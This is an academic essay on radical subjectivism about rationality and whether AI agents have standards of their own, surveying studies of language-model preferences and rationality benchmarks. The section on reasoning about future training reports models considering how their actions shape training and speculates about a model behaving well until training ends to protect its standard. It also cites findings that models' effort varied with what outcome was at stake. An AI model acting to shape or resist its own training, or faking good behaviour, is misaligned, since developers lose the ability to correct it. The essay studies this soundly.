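The axioms do exclude some preferences. Ann can't prefer betting on rain to betting on snow when the prize is one dollar but prefer betting on snow when the prize is two dollars. She also can't prefer a gamble for a prize to the prize itself, as people who enjoy the thrill of gambling might. Neth accepts that these thrill-seekers presumably have credences that this method can't measure. Neth also sets aside people who have no opinion about which of two events is more likely.

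These limits affect the person who wants money, understands percentages and still prefers a 10% chance of $1 million to an 11% chance. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and one lottery pays out on tickets 1 to 10 while another pays out on tickets 11 to 21. Neth's test implies that someone who prefers the first lottery thinks a ticket from 1 to 10 is more likely to be drawn than one from 11 to 21. If the second lottery pays out on tickets 1 to 11 instead, preferring the first violates the axioms and no credences fit that preference. It is hard to say what in this person's choices would make the description of them true, even though the description is not contradictory.

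The standard "choose the act with the lowest expected utility" has a similar problem. Minimising the expected value of u is the same as maximising the expected value of −u, so someone with this standard will behave exactly like a maximiser with the opposite desires. If she burns every banknote she finds, it is unclear why we should say that she wants money. She can't easily tell us, because if she wants to tell the truth and applies her standard to speech, she will lie. Her disappointment when the money is gone might convince us in a few cases. But if everything she did frustrated the desires we ascribed to her, we would have little reason to think she had them.

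Interpretation therefore limits which standards people can have, but this doesn't imply that people must be coherent in every choice. Similarly, a person counts as speaking English only if most of their sentences are roughly grammatical, but there may be nothing wrong with an ungrammatical line in a poem.

Davidson thinks that incoherence is a fault because it goes against the person's own usual way of thinking. He once walked into his neighbours' house, believing it was his own. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being exceptionally kind, and when he noticed unfamiliar furniture, he assumed his wife had bought it. He normally looked for a better hypothesis when he had to invent such strange explanations, so he was violating his own standard without noticing. Radical subjectivists can accept this diagnosis because it judges Davidson by that standard. But it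 applies only to lapses, so it doesn't cover the renter, who makes the same exception every time and defends it.

### Why be an agent?

Constitutivists try to derive norms from the nature of action. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, outlines their argument:

1. Some norms follow from what it is to be an agent, so anyone who systematically ignored them would not be one.
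2. We cannot avoid being agents.
3. Therefore, these norms apply to us whatever we happen to want.

Versions of the argument differ about which feature of agency produces the norms. Korsgaard starts from the idea that agents constitute themselves through what they do, while Velleman starts from an aim he thinks all action has. Taking means to ends is a simple illustration of the argument. Someone who is never inclined to do anything they think would get an egg boiled does not really intend to boil it.

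Chess also has constitutive norms. People who move the knight wherever they like aren't playing chess, but this matters only if they have a reason to play. Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists attribute to all agents. If Korsgaard proves that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent can reply that it doesn't care about acting and is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Constitutivists would then need to give it a reason to be an agent, which they could not find in the nature of agency.

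Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity is a way of acting, including starting and stopping a game of chess. Second, people who ask whether they have reason to be agents are already doing what agents do. Someone who takes a sleeping pill will soon stop acting for the night, but first has to decide that there is good enough reason to take it and then act on that decision. A creature that was truly indifferent to reasons might produce the sounds of Enoch's challenge, as a parrot might, but it would not be asking for a reason.

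Enoch suggests that a shmagent could take part in agency under protest, as people sometimes play chess half-heartedly. A person can also pretend to play chess without really playing it. But as Ferrero points out, nobody can pretend to act without acting, since pretending is itself something that people do intentionally.

This is a good answer to the shmagent, but it doesn't show that the norms of agency are correct. We can't reason for long without relying on memory, but that doesn't make our memories accurate. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that Enoch's objection is weaker than many philosophers think, and that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. It criticizes, among others, constitutivists who base this authority on our inability to escape agency.

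Radical subjectivists can't easily use this doubt against constitutivism. If people's own standards have authority because people have no others to choose by, then the norms of agency have authority too, since people can change their attitude to risk but can't choose without being agents.

However, the norms of agency may not require very much. Ferrero defends the claim that agency is inescapable but doesn't try to derive specific norms from it. He describes agents in general terms as able to shape their conduct in response to what they see as reasons, and to ask each other for reasons and give them. An investor who looks at average returns and one who looks only at the worst year both fit this description, as do people who take one box and people who take two in Newcomb's problem.

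Constitutivists must also allow for bad actions. If every violation of a constitutive norm ended a person's agency, nobody could act irrationally. Ferrero's version of the argument avoids this problem by holding that only systematic failure to follow the norms ends agency. But someone who follows them almost everywhere and makes one deliberate exception is then still an agent, so the argument needs something more to show that the exception is irrational.

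The person whose standard is to follow her first impulse is closer to the limit of what counts as acting on a standard. She can buy a lottery ticket on impulse, but she still has to find a shop and hand over the money. If a new impulse replaced the old one every few seconds, she would never reach the shop. She can act on her standard only because some of her impulses last long enough for her to take the steps needed to get what she wants.

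### Projects that take time

In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) argues that theories of rational choice should start with actions that take time, rather than with momentary preferences. Someone baking a cake may stop to listen to the radio between whipping the eggs and measuring the flour. One more millisecond of radio will never ruin the cake, so at every moment the baker may prefer to keep listening. But a baker who always acts on this preference will never finish the cake. There is no exact moment when the baker must stop, because no exact point separates an acceptable cake from one that is too late or too bad.

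Tenenbaum concludes that people pursuing such ends are permitted to do something other than what they most prefer at the time, and that they must sometimes do so, though not at any particular moment. Someone can therefore be rational at every moment of a project but irrational over the project as a whole.

Expected utility theorists will say there must be a best moment to stop. Tenenbaum argues against this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks, and a scientist pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up one setting. She can never turn it back down. She can barely tell neighbouring settings apart, so each step seems worth taking. But at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly return all the money.

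Suppose there are 1,000 steps, which together pay $100 million. If the pain at the top is worse for her than losing $100 million, the average step does more than $100,000 worth of harm. At least one step must then do more harm than its payment makes up for, even if she can't feel the difference. This suggests that she should stop at some exact setting.

Tenenbaum asks us to imagine that she has no device, but her back already hurts exactly as much as the shocks do at that setting. She would love a new kitchen, and a company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will increase the pain by one imperceptible step. It seems reasonable to accept. But if her wealth and preferences are the same in both cases, a theory on which she should refuse the next shock also implies that she should refuse this offer. Tenenbaum can treat the cases differently because the series of shocks threatens her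 end of living a life relatively free of pain, and the single offer does not.

Long-term projects are a problem for any subjectivism that judges people only by what they approve of at the moment. Suppose Leila starts a novel that she wants to finish within five years. She drafts a chapter, and then every morning she decides to take the day off. For most of that time, one more day off makes no difference to whether she can finish. She approves of each day off, so a theory that judges each day separately implies that she was rational every day. But throughout those five years she wanted to write the novel, and she did not take the means to do it.

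Replacing momentary approval with a stable disposition, or with approval after reflection, doesn't solve the problem if we still judge each day separately. Leila consistently thinks a day off is fine, and she would still think so after reflection. Subjectivists have to let her standard apply to the five years as a whole as well as to each day. A standard can then permit any single day off but forbid taking every day off.

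Some failures do occur at a single moment. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, imagines a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and knows he must register online, but has no intention of registering even though registration is about to close. This seems irrational even if he has done nothing yet to prepare for the race, so a theory that applies only to actions already under way would miss it. Tenenbaum suggests that forming an intention can start an action, followed by a gap like the baker's radio break. Brunero objects that if the swimmer never does anything about the race, there is no action for the gap to be part of. He proposes adding intentions for the future to Tenenbaum's theory so that it would cover both Leila and the swimmer.

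Leila could also avoid violating her standard by giving up the novel. Tenenbaum accepts that reason doesn't forbid people to abandon their ends, but thinks that doing so can still reveal a fault. In one example, two cowards looking for the Holy Grail learn that a deadly rabbit guards the path. One keeps the goal but runs back to hide every time, and so fails to take the means to an end. The other immediately decides that the Grail isn't worth having and goes home. The second coward never fails to take the means to an end, because this coward always gives up the end at the first sign of danger. Tenenbaum still considers the second coward less than ideally rational, because cowardice limits the ability to pursue whatever ends one might have.

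The second coward resembles the king who orders only what would have happened anyway. But radical subjectivists can ask why everyone should want a general ability to pursue dangerous ends. Someone might decide, after long thought, to care only about things they can get safely. Tenenbaum's criticism would apply to this person too. But it relies on an ideal of what an agent should be able to do, and people can act without meeting that ideal.

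### Some standard, or the same standard

The claim that every agent needs some standard is different from the claim that there is one standard that every agent needs. Every language has a grammar, but there is no single grammar that every language has. If S(x, s) means that agent x needs standard s, then

∀x ∃s S(x, s) does not imply ∃s ∀x S(x, s).

The arguments from interpretation and agency are good reasons to accept the first claim. They also support a small part of the second, because everyone who acts must usually take what they believe to be the means to their ends and have beliefs that mostly fit together. But these requirements don't determine how cautious people should be or how many boxes they should take in Newcomb's problem. Tenenbaum's theory has only one basic principle for deriving means from ends, and the theory probably permits even more attitudes to risk than Buchak's.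 If someone has conflicting ends, such as singing as much as possible and training for marathons, the theory requires them to revise at least one but doesn't specify which.

Even these modest requirements count against the most radical form of subjectivism, which leaves it entirely to the agent whether their choices must be coherent. Subjectivists can answer that someone who met none of the requirements would have no standard at all. On this view, the requirements limit which standards are possible but don't overrule any standard a person actually has. Objectivists will reply that a requirement on every possible standard is a universal norm.

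The two sides would still disagree about someone who makes a deliberate exception. Suppose a man takes the means to nearly all his ends. He intends to learn Welsh and knows that he must practise, but refuses to on principle. An objectivist can call him irrational whatever his principle is. The arguments from interpretation and agency show only that he could not treat all his ends this way, though they give us some reason to doubt that he intends to learn Welsh.

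## Whether an artificial agent has standards of its own

Radical subjectivism judges agents by the standards that their own outlooks determine, so it applies to a machine only if the machine has an outlook that can determine a standard. A man who refuses on principle to practise his Welsh has a standard of his own, but it is less obvious that a machine can have one. If it has none, calling it irrational can only mean that it fails by the standard of its makers, its users or whoever is judging it.

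An early paper on this question, Marwala's *Relative rationality* (2019), uses the word "subjective" more narrowly. It cites Senter's 1977 article *Is Rationality Radically Subjective?* and asks whether machines' rationality is subjective. In Marwala's example, Thendo wants to fly from Johannesburg to Cairo and finds two flights with the same utility. He can choose Lufthansa because he likes the sound of it. Marwala says a machine should choose at random so that it doesn't get stuck, and defines machine subjectivity as random choices of this kind. But expected utility theory already permits either flight, so a machine could be subjective in this sense and still follow the orthodox rule.

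Marwala also calls machines subjective because designers must decide how to weigh conflicting goals, such as an aircraft's strength and its fuel consumption, and because machines learn from data that subjective people produced. Both reasons are about the people who design the machine or produce its data, so they don't establish whether the machine has a standard of its own.

### What having a standard requires

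Four conditions seem relevant:

1. **Stable preferences:** the agent chooses in much the same way when the same options come up again, or when someone describes them differently.
2. **Self-representation:** the agent represents its standard as well as acting in line with it.
3. **Self-assessment:** the agent can compare its acts with the standard and treat some of them as mistakes.
4. **Endorsement:** the agent approves of the standard, and this approval is more than a repetition of its training.

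Some versions of radical subjectivism could drop the requirement of self-representation, since an agent might follow standards it cannot state, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Self-assessment is harder to drop, because without it we could not tell whether Nadia has a strict rule against smoking that she sometimes breaks or a lenient one that she keeps.

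A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than that. Its behaviour is stable, and the setting represents a temperature. But nothing in the thermostat represents the rule that the room should be kept at that temperature, or checks whether the thermostat is following that rule. If the sensor sticks and the room reaches 30 degrees, the owner can reasonably complain, but the thermostat has not violated a standard of its own.

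A typical chess program gives each position a score, searches through possible continuations and plays the move that leads to the best score. With more time to analyse a game it has lost, it may mark one of its own moves as a blunder, much as Broome's adder finds an error by adding the column again. So the moves it makes can differ from the moves its own scoring supports. However, it can't evaluate whether the scoring is right or whether winning matters. If a programmer reversed the sign of every score, the program would start choosing moves that lead to defeat, and nothing in it would count against the change. So it has at most a standard for moves, and it does not endorse that standard.

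Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further, partly on people's feedback, to act as a helpful assistant. A language-model agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. It can write down a standard, compare its work with that standard and write that it approves of the standard. But it learned from an enormous amount of human writing about standards, so it would probably produce such statements whether or not it had a standard of its own. What models choose and do is better evidence.

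### Forced choices

Broome's test for a steady disposition would require repeating a decision many times from the same starting point, which researchers can do with a language model but not with a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

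They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by an amount equal to the square root, it is 84%.

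The larger the language model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes produced circular preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When the models could answer in their own words, the largest chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions among software logs.

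Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preferences between lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral fifth option, it chose neutral for every pair.

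These findings are compatible, since someone who thinks two lives are equally valuable might still lean towards saving one of them if forced to choose, much as Ann can choose vanilla without judging it better. On the reflective reading of radical subjectivism, the neutral answer would be better evidence of the model's standard than the forced one. But the neutral answer may be a formula the model learned in training, and GPT-4o's forced choices between lives were too regular to be random.

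### Rewording and reordering

Models sometimes choose the same letter even when researchers swap the options. Mazeika and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o's choices between a car and three sums of money.

| Options | Choice when the money is option A | Choice when the car is option A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or a car | Car | Car |
| $3,000 or a car | Money | Car |
| $10,000 or a car | Money | Money |

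They interpret the middle row as the model expressing indifference by answering "A". As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders makes the utilities much better at predicting other choices. But the model might instead have a slight bias towards "A" that outweighs a weak preference for the car or the money. Averaging would cancel this bias too, so better predictions don't show which explanation is right. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the stricter view that a model whose choice changes with the order is responding to the form of the question and not expressing a preference.

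Later studies disagree about how common such effects are. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, models choosing between sooner and later rewards made the same choice in both orders 92% to 98% of the time when the question gave no time horizon, but several model families were less stable at some horizons. *AuAu* (2026), which tests models for authoritarian leanings, found that reversing the answers changed the average rating by only 0.03. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found an order bias in every model it tested, though the bias was smaller in larger models.

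Other changes had large effects. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four wordings of two trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. It repeated each version 100 times and found differences of 69 to 100 percentage points between wordings, although some wordings may have affected the results by making models refuse to answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined models that researchers had trained on different mixtures of opinions. In most cases, reversing the order of the possible answers also reversed the direction in which the mixture shifted the models' answers. The training evidently changed the models' choices, but not simply by giving them an opinion.

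Framing effects don't show that people lack preferences, so they can't show that models lack them either. Gilboa's students were embarrassed that their answers had changed with the framing, which suggests that they had a standard and had violated it. Researchers could show a model its inconsistent answers and ask it to reconsider, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people. But a model that had learned to please its users might accept any criticism, including a mistaken one.

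### One ranking or several

Even with the wording and order held fixed, a model's most frequent choices may not form a consistent ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items. The models had to choose which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which joke was funnier, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

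The researchers used a stricter test than counting circles to find out whether such results were just noise. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If it has a single ranking and every item is equally subject to noise, it must choose A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% would fail the test without forming a circle. The failures were too large and too common for a single ranking to explain, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

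This seems to conflict with the low rate of circles that Mazeika and colleagues found, but the studies differ. It is easier to be consistent about ten dollars and an asteroid than about 50 jokes. Chawla and colleagues' models were also fairly small, and in Mazeika and colleagues' study, coherence increased with size. That study's statistical model also lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, so it can fit some choices that fail the stricter test. It can't fit a real circle, because the outcome with the higher average utility must be chosen more than half the time.

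Chawla and colleagues think a model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. They suggest this happens because models learn from the writing of millions of authors and the feedback of many people, and these people have incompatible values. They estimate that one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about whom to sacrifice, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required nearly five. Choices pooled from many humans required between two and three. But OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city was larger also required nearly five rankings. Differences in values can't explain those answers, so some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing.

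If a model switches between rankings, then on the momentary reading of radical subjectivism it has a new standard with each answer and will hardly ever be irrational. On the stable reading, it may have no single standard for whom to sacrifice, as an ambivalent person may have none for choosing between two careers. It could still have stable standards for other questions.

### Whether preferences affect what models do

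In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Seven language models first chose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The researchers told the models that if judges chose a piece as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the pieces without being told which outcome was tied to each.

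| What the researchers changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, compared with a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference, even when a thousand lives were at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferred outcomes motivate it.

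The appeal to do well improved the models' work, so they had not been doing their best before. The harmful outcomes made it worse, so their work sometimes depended on what the sponsor would fund. This counts against defending the models by comparing them to a conscientious translator, who works equally hard for every client. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

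If having a standard involves being disposed to choose by it, these rankings belong to a standard that covers some decisions about outcomes but not how much effort to make. That is a limited standard, but people can also have strong opinions about distant countries without those opinions affecting how they do their own work.

### Reasoning about future training

Some recent evidence bears more directly on self-assessment and endorsement. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that the language model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. Reinforcement learning makes actions that earn high scores more likely. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action in this way, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in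 future. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training.

OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it considered the effects of training and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training or for an attempt to receive a negative reward.

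These cases show that a model can represent its dispositions as something its present actions might change, and can treat this as a reason to act differently. Nadia does something similar if she avoids parties so as not to smoke, but a chess program does nothing like this. When a model requests a negative reward, it also seems to be assessing itself, since it treats its own output as something training should discourage.

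They do not show that a model endorses its standard. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from reward-seeking, in which models reason about how to obtain high scores. If so, GLM-5.3 might reason about protecting good behaviour because such reasoning earned rewards, just as an employee might defend a company's values to win a promotion. The model also seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as its developers' goals, which it could do whether it endorsed them or was only obeying. The reasoning was also only occasional, so it may not express a stable disposition.

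### The same behaviour, different standards

Even if we knew everything a model would do, we might still not know its standard. Suppose an agent can save or delete a file, and always saves it. Several combinations of goals and decision rules would explain this.

| Value of saving | Value of deleting | Decision rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the highest value | Save |
| −1 | 0 | Take the lowest value | Save |
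| 0 | 0 | Save, whatever the values | Save |

If u is the utility in the top row, the next agent has utility −u and minimises it. The two agents still rank options the same way under uncertainty. An option with a 70% chance of saving the file has an expected value of 0.7 for one agent and −0.7 for the other, so both rank it between saving the file and deleting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They represent an agent's goals by a reward function, R, and use the term "planner" for the rule, p, that turns goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's behaviour is then

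π = p(R).

Any behaviour is compatible with any goals, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goals are. More observation doesn't help, since this holds even if we know what the agent would do in every situation, including what it would say about its goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour would not lead us to the one we would find sensible, with recognisable goals and familiar human weaknesses, because other explanations are simpler. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so minimising −u is about as simple as maximising u. Another simple explanation gives the agent one point for whatever it actually does and nothing for anything else, which makes every agent perfectly rational.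 The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

One proposed way to narrow down what an agent's goals could be is to assume that its apparent biases are efficient uses of limited thinking power. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that this is extremely difficult to apply, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The paper concludes that we need "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption.

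A radical subjectivist has to be careful about what to assume when interpreting an agent. If we assume that an agent nearly maximises expected utility, we will treat every departure from that rule as a mistake or as evidence of unusual beliefs. We will then never discover an agent with a different standard, even if there are many.

We can also inspect how an artificial agent works. A chess program's code contains both the scores and the instruction for using them. Many chess programs score a position from the point of view of the player about to move, which after the program's own move is the opponent, so they choose the move that leads to the *lowest* score. Such a program minimises −u, but nobody thinks it wants to lose and keeps making mistakes. Maximising u and minimising −u differ here only in sign convention, and there is no hidden fact about which description is correct.

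Other alternatives differ in substance. Nadia's strict and lenient rules, for example, differ on which cigarettes are mistakes. To settle a question like this about a language model, we would have to find out which of its outputs it treats as errors. Mazeika and colleagues predicted models' utilities from their internal activity, more accurately for larger models. This shows that a model contains information about its ranking, but not whether the choices that depart from the ranking are mistakes by the model's own standard or exceptions that the standard allows.

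### Whose standard is it?

Even a standard we could identify might seem to belong to the developer and not the model. AI companies write documents setting out how their models should behave, and expect to revise them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI's document is meant for models up to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Developers can also replace a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used one language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with six simulated citizens voting on each question. They then trained a second, small model on the results of about 10,000 votes, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

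One reply is that people's standards come from outside too. Genes, parents and schools shape them, and nobody could choose a first standard without already having one to choose by. If an outside origin kept a standard from being one's own, people would have no standards of their own, and radical subjectivism would apply to nobody. Even if an artificial agent's standards are easy to replace, they could still be its own, because a head injury could replace a person's standards too.

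Not every trained preference is the designer's, either. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. But being unintended doesn't make the preference the model's own, just as a misprint the author didn't intend doesn't express an opinion held by the book.

A better form of the objection concerns whether an agent can use one of its standards to revise another. Someone whose parents taught them both obedience and kindness may come to reject obedience because it sometimes requires cruelty. Both standards came from outside, but the person used one to revise the other. A chess program can't do this. A language model can write a similar criticism of what it learned, and may act on it for the rest of a conversation, but this normally doesn't change the underlying model.

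Training could make such a change last, so the reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported matters. A model that acts to influence its training would be helping to shape its later standard. If it did so consistently, in unfamiliar situations and even when this lowered its scores, it would be much harder to say that it was only repeating what its developers had taught it. Mazeika and colleagues found a possible hint of this in larger models, which tended to rank a future lower the more it would reverse their current preferences. But they point out that ranking a future low is not the same as resisting it.

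The best evidence that a model endorses its standard would also worry its developers. A model that protected its standard from training might be protecting a bad one, and it could behave well until training ended in order to keep it. Under radical subjectivism, this would be rational if the model's own standard permitted it, though the developers could still have excellent reasons to stop it.

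## Specifying and evaluating the rationality of an AI agent

Radical subjectivism is a theory of which acts are rational. It does not address how an agent should decide or what kind of agent a developer should build, which are separate questions.

### Acts, methods and designs

A criterion of rationality specifies what makes an act rational, while a decision procedure is a method of choosing. Philosophers who discuss causal decision theory usually have a criterion in mind, but people who build AI systems often have in mind a procedure that a program could run.

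Someone can accept a criterion for rational choice without accepting it as a procedure for making choices. If a program has a minute to buy a share but spends an hour calculating which one to buy, it would do better with a rough rule that takes a second, even though its formula is right. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi 2023) reviews several goals that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has distinguished for such cases. "Calculative rationality" requires only that a program would eventually find the best act, perhaps too late to perform it. "Bounded optimality" requires a program to do at least as well as any other program could with the same computing resources.

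A developer may even have reason to build a program that violates the criterion the developer accepts. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each copy must cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. The table gives the payoff to one copy.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $5 | $1 |

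On the causal criterion, each copy should defect, because it gets more that way whatever the other does. But the copies run the same code and will make the same choice, so the developer is choosing between a total of $6 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. A developer who accepts the causal criterion should therefore build a program that cooperates with its copies. A program that follows the causal criterion could rewrite its own code to do this, but only in advance, as with Newcomb's predictor.

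The criterion for a good decision is plausibly the same for machines and people, just as the rules of arithmetic are. But a designer can still have reason to build an agent whose procedure doesn't always follow that criterion, as someone who knows arithmetic can have reason to build a calculator that rounds its answers. People who judge decision theories by their success, as Greene does, can bring the criterion and the procedure closer together by counting an act as rational if the most successful procedure would select it.

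Radical subjectivism is only a criterion of rational choice. It doesn't settle how a program should search for acts that meet the program's standard, or whether anyone should have built a program with that standard. Building the program is the developer's act, so a radical subjectivist would judge it by the developer's own standard.

A developer who accepts radical subjectivism cannot use "build a rational agent" as a specification, because it would be too easy to satisfy. The developer has a lot of influence over which standard the program ends up with, and so could make almost any conduct rational by giving the program a standard that permits it.

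### Three answer keys

An evaluator needs a standard for scoring an agent's choices. This could be a theory that applies to every agent, the agent's own standard, or the standard of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. An invented example shows how much the scores can differ.

A company uses an AI agent to buy parts. In each of 20 purchases, the agent must choose between a fixed price and a variable one. The variable price always has a 90% chance of being $900 and a 10% chance of being $1,900.

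- **The buyer** has told the agent to minimise expected cost. The variable price has an expected cost of 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 1,900 = $1,000, so the agent should accept a fixed price only if it is below $1,000.
- **The agent** states a more risk-averse rule, which is to avoid the highest possible bill. This rule favours any fixed price below $1,900.
- **An outside evaluator** applies expected utility theory and assumes some aversion to risk, by treating the badness of a bill as the square of its size. The variable price is then as bad as a certain bill of √(0.9 × 900² + 0.1 × 1,900²), or about $1,044.

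The fixed price is never above $1,800, and the agent accepts it every time.

| Fixed price | Purchases | Expected utility | Agent's own rule | Buyer's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | 11 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| $1,010 to $1,040 | 3 | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| $1,050 to $1,800 | 6 | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| **Score** | **20** | **70%** | **100%** | **55%** |

When deciding whether to keep the agent, the buyer should consider both the 55% and the size of the losses. Paying $1,020 when the alternative has an expected cost of $1,000 wastes $20 on average, while paying $1,800 wastes $800.

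The 100% score is evidence that the agent follows its stated rule, so the buyer can predict its purchases from that rule. It also helps explain the lower scores, since the agent made no mistakes in applying the rule. To save money, the buyer would have to change the rule rather than tell the agent to check its work.

The 70% figure is useful for comparing this agent with others that have different rules and work for different buyers. But it depends heavily on the utility function the evaluator chose. If the evaluator measured the badness of a bill by its 43rd power instead of its square, all 20 purchases would maximise expected utility. Such an attitude to money would be absurdly cautious, but it would not violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

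### How existing tests choose their key

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed external answer key. It divides economic rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic to auction design, and tests 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each question has one correct answer, derived from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or, where these leave the answer open, from the added assumption that utility is proportional to money. The purchasing agent would score 55% on this key, since someone who values money this way should minimise expected cost.

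Raman and colleagues chose their key as a simple point of reference and don't claim that it is right in every circumstance. They let users decide which elements count and how. A user could even reward a model for reproducing human biases, which would make sense if the model were replacing people in an experiment.

"STEER: Assessing the Economic Rationality of Large Language Models" tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 63.6% of answers correct. It did well on easy questions but no better than guessing on the harder questions about strategy. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. These models are now far out of date, so what the test counted as a mistake is more interesting than the scores. It penalised the "certainty effect", which is giving extra weight to outcomes that are certain, as most people do in the Allais choices. On a scale where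 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.079 at avoiding this effect, and 0.508 when it had to explain its reasoning. An agent that deliberately followed Buchak's theory of risk could lose marks for showing this effect, however well it reasoned.

Where economists' advice is ambiguous, Raman and colleagues ask for a particular kind of answer, such as a strategy from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An evaluator could handle Newcomb's problem in the same way. The questions "What would a causalist do?" and "What would an evidentialist do?" have correct answers, so they test whether a model understands the theories. "What would you do?" reveals which theory the model tends to follow, but the evaluator can mark the answer right or wrong only by assuming that one theory is correct. *STEER-ME* (2025), a successor to the original test,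 assesses microeconomic reasoning.

Other tests combine several scoring standards. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of groups. Some of its questions have correct answers, but others are questionnaire items that give a model a higher score for reporting that it enjoys hard thinking or regulates its emotions. Disliking hard thinking does not make someone irrational, and a model's report that it enjoys thinking is weak evidence of anything.

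The way they score cooperation shows how the choice of answer key can decide the result. In the game theory part of the test, a model that plays a prisoner's dilemma once, or a known number of times, scores higher the more often it defects. In the part on groups, the game has no fixed end, and models score higher for reaching outcomes that are good for both players. Most models scored below humans on game theory, and almost all scored above humans on cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the strategic games were too complex for most models, but a general tendency to cooperate could also produce both results.

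The players in these games were instances of the same model, much like the two copies of the program. A model that cooperates because it expects its opponent to reason as it does will earn more money than one that defects but receive a lower score for rationality, which an evidentialist would dispute. The games would test strategic reasoning more fairly if the models had no reason to think they were playing against copies of themselves.

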